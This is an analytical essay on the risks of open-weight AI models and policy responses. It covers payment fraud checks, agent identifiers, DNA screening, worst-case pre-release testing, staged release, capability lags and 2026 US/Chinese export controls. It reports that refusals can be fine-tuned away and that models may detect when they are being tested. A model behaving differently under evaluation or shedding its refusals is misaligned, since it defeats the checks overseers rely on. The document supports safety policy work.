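A bank has a hook in its own runtime, so it doesn't need one in the wholesaler's. The bank operates the software that moves the money, and no payment order takes effect until that software accepts it. The first two premises still hold, but here the operator wants the monitor.

When the invoice agent sends a €4,800 payment order, the bank sees the wholesaler's credentials, the amount, the receiving account and the time. It can compare these with the wholesaler's earlier payments. It doesn't see the invoice, the email about new bank details or the change to the supplier ledger. If the agent uses the wholesaler's ordinary login, the bank may not know that an agent is involved, let alone which model it runs on.

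The bank can still catch the fraud. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and, if it doesn't, warn the payer before the transfer goes out. If the fraudster's account isn't in the printing firm's name, the wholesaler gets a warning, whether or not it monitors its agent. Someone still has to act on the warning, and an agent that hasn't been told to stop for one might carry on. Businesses that send payments in batches can also opt out of the check.

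The fraudster's bank sees the receiving side of the transfer, perhaps a new account that gets €4,800 from a stranger and is emptied the same day. Neither bank sees the model that wrote the emails. But both are large, licensed companies that a regulator can find and inspect, so it is far easier to impose a duty on them than on the fraudster.

### Identifying an agent at the door

A receiving system could set better rules if it knew when it was dealing with an agent. An agent identifier is a credential that shows which agent is acting and who is responsible for it. With one, the bank could set a lower payment limit for the wholesaler's agent than for the wholesaler's finance director, or ask a person to confirm any payment to a new account.

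An agent can prove its identity to a website by signing each request with a secret key. The website checks the signature against a public key that the agent's operator has published. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, published the underlying method in 2024 and set up a group in 2025 to adapt it for bots. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests that year. Adoption is voluntary, and the EU's AI Act doesn't require an agent to identify itself to a website.

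A signature proves who holds the key, not which weights the agent runs on. A hobbyist could create a key for an agent built on any downloaded model, and a fraudster's agent could omit the signature and use an ordinary browser, as a person would. The usefulness of identifiers depends on how websites treat visitors without them. A shop might let signed agents order freely and ask everyone else to pass an extra check. That would give honest operators a reason to identify their agents without anyone inspecting a runtime. It would also burden people who browse privately, and a site that made the check too annoying would lose customers.

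### Screening orders for DNA

DNA suppliers make physical DNA from sequences that customers send them. They can compare each sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Both checks apply whether the sequence came from an open-weight model, a closed one or a textbook.

At the end of 2025, screening of gene synthesis orders was still largely voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, had screened orders since 2009. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. An executive order in May 2025 called for a revised framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. Britain had published non-binding guidance, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a draft Biotech Act. Tse and colleagues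 list mandatory sequence checks as one way to make society more resilient to misuse.

As long as some suppliers don't screen, a determined customer can look for one of them. A customer might also split an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole sequence. Binding rules would close the easiest of these routes, but only if suppliers in many countries followed them.

### Uses that no one else sees

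A receiving system can check only what reaches it, and by then part of the harm may have happened:

| Use of a private model | First outside system that could notice | What has already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud | The victim's mailbox, then a bank | The fraudster has a convincing email |
| An attack on a company's network | The company's network | The attacker may have found a flaw by studying the software offline |
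| Making a dangerous virus | A DNA supplier, if the person orders DNA | The person has a design and instructions |
| Advice on following someone unnoticed | None | The person has the advice |
| A sexual image of a child | None, unless someone shares it | The image exists |

The last two rows are the hardest for any defence outside the runtime. Advice appears only on the screen, and the person who acts on it may use no technology beyond a car. An image generator takes no further action after making the image. A website can remove uploaded copies, but not images that stay on one computer.

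### Strengthening defences

Since outsiders can't watch every private model, societies could try to make misuse less damaging. Tse and colleagues define societal resilience as a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harms caused by AI. Their examples include DNA screening, better network security and teaching people to recognise misinformation.

Such defences, unlike anything attached to a model, work regardless of which model an attacker uses. A bank's check on the payee's name works against frauds written by hand or by any model, including new ones. It also helps people who have never heard of open weights. But defences take time and money, much of it from people who had no say in the release. A hospital may need weeks to install a security update because it can't switch off its equipment whenever a flaw comes to light. During those weeks, an attacker with a downloaded model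 needs to find only one machine without the update.

Open-weight models can speed up defenders too. A company can adapt one to its own systems and use it to look for flaws in confidential software without sending the code to anyone. It can also use one for work that closed tools refuse, as the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in did. Tse and colleagues accept that releasing these models also equips attackers. In their view, whether a release reduces overall risk depends on whether defences improve and spread faster than the models' abilities and attackers' access to them.

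The race between attackers and defenders is likely to go differently in different fields. In software, a defender who finds a flaw first can publish a fix that protects everyone who installs it, so giving defenders a capable model may well help more than it hurts. Payments are similar, because a few large banks can protect millions of customers at once. Biology is less favourable to defenders. A model may help design a vaccine in days, but testing, making and distributing it takes much longer, and a virus can spread in the meantime.

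## Deciding before release

A developer controls every copy of a model until it publishes the weights, so the decision to publish is the last one that can keep a capability from everyone who might misuse it. Many people reasonably infer that, because nobody can reliably monitor an open-weight model after release, its developer should meet a stricter standard beforehand than a company opening a closed service. How much stricter the standard should be depends on how much harm monitoring would have prevented, what testing can reveal, and what other developers have already published.

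### How much stricter

Suppose a closed service's filters, bans and investigations prevent a share *s* of the serious harm that people would otherwise do with its model. If the unprotected model would lead to harm *H*, then

harm from the closed service = (1 − *s*) × *H*

harm from the published model = *H*

A published model would do no more harm than the closed service only if its potential for harm were at most (1 − *s*) times as large. This limit is half the closed model's potential if *s* is 50%, but only a tenth below it if *s* is 10%. The threat reports from OpenAI and Anthropic show that *s* is above zero, but nobody can work out its size from them. The formula also assumes that the same people use both models, but publication adds people the closed service would have turned away.

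Irreversibility is a separate reason for caution. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later but can't undo an open release. The invented figures below show why this matters for a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous.

| Choice | Result if safe | Average result if dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a closed service and withdraw it if trouble appears | +10 | −10 | +8.0 |
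| Publish now | +10 | −100 | −1.0 |
| Test first, with a test that always finds the danger | +9 | 0 | +8.1 |
| Test first, with a test that finds the danger half the time | +9 | −50 | +3.1 |
| Wait, learn nothing and publish anyway | +9 | −100 | −1.9 |

A short delay before release has little downside and can be very useful, but only if the developer learns something from it and would act on bad news. Waiting and then publishing regardless is worse than publishing at once. The case for a stricter decision therefore depends largely on better tests.

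### Worst-case testing

An ordinary safety test measures how a model behaves as its developer built it. It is a poor guide to how an open-weight model may behave after release, because an attacker can remove the model's refusals. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test modified versions, and to give auditors full access to the weights so that they can do the same. Ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could get from the model, and testing modified versions brings the estimate closer to the maximum.

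Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI made versions of the model that were as capable as they could make them in biology and cybersecurity. They then compared these versions with closed models and other open-weight models on tests of dangerous skills. The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below "High", the level at which its safety policy calls for extra safeguards. The modified gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance what people could already download. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

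Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, ran a milder test than OpenAI's on its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that it trained versions to comply with harmful requests, and that these did no better on dangerous tasks than existing open-weight models. The test shows what an attacker gains by removing refusals, whereas OpenAI also tried to make its model more skilled. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release, so the result depends less on the company's own judgement.

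Even a thorough worst-case test covers only the attacks that the testers can think of and afford to try. After publication, the tools around the weights improve even though the weights stay the same. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI describes an example from October 2026, when it found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. The model did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Tse and colleagues also warn that leading models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a good result may partly reflect how a model behaves under testing.

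### Marginal risk

A worst-case test measures what a model can do. Marginal risk is what its release adds:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

If a criminal can already get the same help from a search engine or another download, publishing one more model changes little. But it is hard to decide what counts as already available. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with both closed and open-weight models, while Thinking Machines mainly asked what Inkling added to existing open-weight models.

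Comparing an open-weight model with closed models can make its release look safer than it is. A closed model may have the same skill but refuse to use it for a stranger, or report the attempt. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. A fair comparison would count only the help that a determined person could get from the closed model.

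A release can also add risk without being the most capable model in any field, for instance if it runs on a cheaper machine or is easier to use. Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make an existing harmful skill easier to use, and concluded that they added no material risk.

### Lower thresholds

A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. Tse and colleagues recommend setting this threshold lower for open-weight models than for closed ones. They weigh four factors together: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society can withstand the harm. Publishing the weights makes the first two worse, since the model may run anywhere and every kind of attacker gets it at once.

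The result places a model in one of three zones. Developers can publish models in the green zone with ordinary precautions. They should restrict access to models in the yellow zone or release them in stages, and they should suspend the release of models in the red zone. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, only wider measures such as better network security remain.

This is a useful way to organise the decision, but Tse and colleagues give no figure for how much lower the threshold should be. Lowering it could also count the same problem twice. If a developer tests a model with its safeguards removed, the result already reflects their loss, so the lower threshold should make up only for what the test leaves out, such as the loss of monitoring and the larger number of possible attackers.

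Tse and colleagues suggest that the low threshold could rise as outsiders find flaws and defences improve. Özcan and colleagues likewise want tiered release that depends on demonstrated safety, instead of a single choice between open and closed.

### Releasing in stages

Staged release expands access in steps so the developer can learn from each group before admitting the next. Thinking Machines describes a possible sequence that starts with selected defenders, then admits the public through a monitored service, and ends with open weights. Between the last two stages, the developer can let customers fine-tune the model on its servers. This gives customers much of the benefit of open weights, while the developer can still monitor them and cut off their access.

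Early access lets defenders fix flaws before attackers have the same tool, as Anthropic intended when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations. With a monitored public service, the developer can see what kinds of misuse people attempt. The logs don't reveal what people would do in private, but they are a better guide than guesswork.

GLM-5.3 is the clearest example of staged release among leading open-weight models. Z.AI announced on 14 August 2026 that vetted security partners would get access first. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October that the weights were public, so the partners had at most about ten weeks' head start. Z.AI's joint account with Concordia AI doesn't report what the partners found, which flaws anyone fixed in that time, or what result would have stopped publication. The release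 shows that a Chinese company with strong competitors was willing to wait, but it is much weaker evidence that waiting made anyone safer.

A delay between offering a model as a service and releasing its weights isn't always staging in this sense. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot offered the model through its API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. A date announced in advance leaves little room for a bad result to change the plan. Thinking Machines hasn't solved this problem either, since it says it still has to decide what evidence should justify moving to the next stage and what should halt the process.

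### How far behind open models are

The time between a closed model and an open-weight model of similar ability indicates how long defenders have to prepare. Recent estimates range from about three months to seven:

| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
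| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | The leading models since January | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |

The UK figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on simulated networks. One of these tests was a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. For models from January to September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months behind the frontier.

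Part of the disagreement comes from testing different skills. An open-weight model may be close behind closed models in writing and ordinary programming but further behind in hacking. The length of the task matters too, as AISI's two results show. AISI treats its network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and AISI can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

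The lag also depends on when it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. A lag measured on release day will nearly always look shorter than one measured between releases.

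The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not. According to the same analysis, however, people who run private tests may use outside hosts that serve open-weight models badly, which could exaggerate the gap.

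Measuring the lag in months can also understate the difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking skill in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and said it couldn't predict from its July figures whether open-weight models would soon make similar jumps. Later the institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's software. The model beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

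These figures exclude models that companies keep private. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with such models. If laboratories share them with defenders, the defenders have longer to prepare than the table suggests.

### Two gaps that answer different questions

The gap between a new open-weight model and the best closed model mainly measures warning time. The new model's marginal risk depends more on how it compares with the best model that people can already download. On Raschka's scale, the leading closed model scored 368 in December, Kimi K3.1 Pro 337 and Amazon Ergo 323. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for almost a month when Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, so Ergo added little general ability to what an attacker could get. It could still add risk in a particular field or by being easier to use.

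Moonshot's decision was different because its model was well behind the leading closed model. Still, the release gave people a more capable model than any they could already run in private. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter measures for models well below the closed frontier. That advice could fail if closed models improved much faster than open ones, because the best open-weight model could then qualify for lighter measures while being the most dangerous model people could run unmonitored.

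Lower costs can widen access even when ability doesn't improve. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts might not help much if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

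### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models set off a public argument. More than 200 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories think open weights can spread the benefits of AI, lower prices and give customers control over their own data and tools. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

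Anthropic, which did not sign, replied on 27 July that it had never called for a ban on open-weight models. It argued that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like Anthropic from competition without stopping criminals. It wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and would use the results to judge whether openness adds risk. It worries more that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful models, whether or not they publish them, so it also supports tighter controls on chips and action against the large-scale use of closed models' answers to copy their abilities.

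Thinking Machines starts from the view that people should be able to shape the models they use. It proposes to "choose the most open option the evidence supports" at each step, and to work on society's defences in the meantime. A model too risky to publish today might become safe to publish once those defences improve.

Other writers want the government to have the power to stop a release. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a company's business decision to publish a model's weights shouldn't excuse the model from tests that closed models have to pass. He gives the example of Meta, whose closed Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during testing. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less. He opposes a general ban on open-weight models but would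 outlaw those that fail the tests.

Some doubt that this would work because they expect restrictions to move the risk elsewhere. R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether limiting access to one supplier controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. An article in Just Security predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models without slowing China. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it is too late to reserve powerful hacking tools for people with good intentions.

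#### Facts and values

These positions have more in common than the argument suggested. The signatories, Anthropic and MacCarthy all reject a ban on open weights as a category. Their remaining disagreements are of different kinds:

| Question | Competing answers | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does wide access help defenders more than attackers? | The signatories expect so; Anthropic finds the opposite at least as likely | Evidence from each field |
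| Can a ban keep a dangerous model from criminals? | MacCarthy thinks it would make access much harder; Uren thinks the time has passed | Evidence of how offenders obtain and run models |
| Would limits on American models shift users to Chinese ones? | Just Security's article predicts it | Figures on which models people adopt |
| Who should have to prove their case? | The signatories put more of the burden on those who would restrict; MacCarthy puts it on developers | A judgement about which mistake is worse |
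| Which concentration of power is more worrying? | The signatories stress a few AI companies; Anthropic stresses authoritarian governments | Partly evidence, partly political values |

Uren's claim that open-weight models had closed the gap was too strong for hacking, given AISI's figures from the following month. But a lag of four to seven months is still short for a hospital that needs weeks to install one update. MacCarthy is right that hubs and clouds can make a model harder to get, but wrong to suggest that criminals would have to use them. Criminals can pass copies to one another and run smaller models on their own machines.

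The disagreement about proof is harder to resolve with data. The signatories favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is a sensible rule for a service that its operator can withdraw. With published weights, harm may be demonstrated too late for effective action, so a government that follows this rule has to accept some irreversible mistakes. A government that demands proof of safety will sometimes block a harmless model that a university or small business needed.

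Both sides of the argument have commercial interests. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or products that benefit from free models, and Anthropic sells a closed model. This is a reason to check their factual claims, though it doesn't make them false.

### From watching the risk to controlling exports

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. This monitoring meant collecting evidence about models and their effects, since the government, like developers, couldn't watch private use.

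A January 2025 rule went further for closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that it put certain closed weights under export control but excluded any weights that a developer had published. The exclusion is understandable, because a licence can't control a file that is already public, but it awkwardly let a company escape the rule by publishing its model's weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, and its AI plan that July encouraged open-weight models.

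The United States first applied export controls to an AI model, rather than to chips, with its June 2026 directive against Fable 5, according to Lawfare. Khawam notes that the government treated access to a model on Anthropic's servers as an export. The government has since set up a voluntary safety review for AI models. MacCarthy reports that the review appears to exclude open-weight models and is voluntary only in name, because companies that refuse may face export controls.

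#### China's draft

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026, in a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its list of restricted and forbidden exports. According to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, the draft would, for example, forbid exports of technology that uses AI to generate and vary malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software flaws.

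The commerce ministry takes almost the opposite approach to the American directive. Foreigners may keep using Chinese models through an API, website or app, even if the models contain restricted technology. Installing such a model on a foreign customer's own machines would count as an export. Publishing restricted technology as open source would get an automatic licence, which the ministry describes as practically immediate, and technology that is already public would fall outside the controls.

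The draft is therefore less of a barrier to open weights than its title suggests. Its main effect on an ordinary release may be that the government hears about it beforehand. It is less clear how the ban on malicious-code technology would apply to a general model that can also write attack code, as GLM-5.3 can. Officials could read the ban broadly enough to stop a release, or narrowly enough to cover only specialised tools.

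Notice No. 48 from China's Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), took effect immediately and requires exporters to register listed technologies before transferring them or licensing their use abroad, until the final list takes effect. Exporters must name the recipient and the country on the form, a requirement that suits a contract with one customer better than a download open to everyone.

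The draft had not stopped the leading Chinese releases by the time its public comment period ended on 15 November. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to state television, which reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them for use overseas. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.

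China could still adopt a stricter policy. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. China's reasons may differ from American ones, because it wants to protect its technology as well as prevent attacks. A company that withholds its weights for commercial reasons still reduces what others can download.

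### If other developers don't comply

A developer that withholds a model achieves little if another soon publishes a similar one. Suppose *n* developers could each publish such a model, and each independently withholds it with probability *p*. The chance that nobody publishes is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. If each developer withholds 90% of the time, that chance is about 59% with five developers and 35% with ten. A voluntary standard therefore becomes less reliable as more companies become able to build similar models.

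Withholding a model can still give defenders time. If the next comparable model appears four months later, they gain four months to use whatever access they have to closed models. That helps a lot if they use the time to fix known flaws, but very little if they lack access or staff. Waiting gains almost no time if the developer's model is no better than those people can already download, as with Amazon's Ergo on Raschka's scale.

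There are also signs that some foreign developers will cooperate. Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3 and helped write a risk framework, and the Chinese government now cites AI-written malware as a reason for controls. In September the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. MacCarthy suggests making access to the American market depend on passing safety tests. That would matter more to a company with American customers than to a developer that publishes weights for prestige or on its government's instructions.

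When a developer refuses to test, outsiders can still test the published model, as AISI did with GLM-5.2. They can't withdraw it, but they can tell banks, hospitals and software companies what to prepare for.

### If defenders lose access

Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in used GLM-5.2 because closed tools refused to help, so the harm to defenders is more than theoretical. Staged release partly answers the objection by giving vetted defenders access before the public. But vetting favours large organisations that the developer already knows. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains important software may still have to wait for the public release.

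Wider early access would help defenders, though Thinking Machines acknowledges that each expansion admits more people who might misuse the model. A developer could reduce this risk by offering a service that examines a defender's software without giving out the weights, but that wouldn't suit organisations that can't send confidential code to another company.

The objection is weaker in biology than in software. Anthropic fears that a capable model could help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. If developers can separate a model's biological skills from its other skills, restricting the former and publishing the rest would hinder most defenders little.

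### Small risks that add up

Marginal risk can also mislead when developers assess one release at a time. Suppose each new model may be up to 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available. Every release passes the test, but after ten such releases the danger has grown by

1.05<sup>10</sup> − 1 ≈ 63%

Each release also raises the baseline against which the next is judged. Two companies with equally capable models can each cite the other's expected release as a reason to publish. Each may be right that its own decision changes little, even though the two decisions together create the risk.

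Measuring every model against a fixed baseline, such as the models available in 2024, would show the accumulated growth, but it would be a poor rule for single releases because holding back one more model can't undo earlier ones. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review whether the overall trend should change the threshold. A single developer can measure what its own model adds, but it has little reason to take responsibility for the total. A government or joint body would have to track the total and set a limit before the next developer could point out that it had already been passed.
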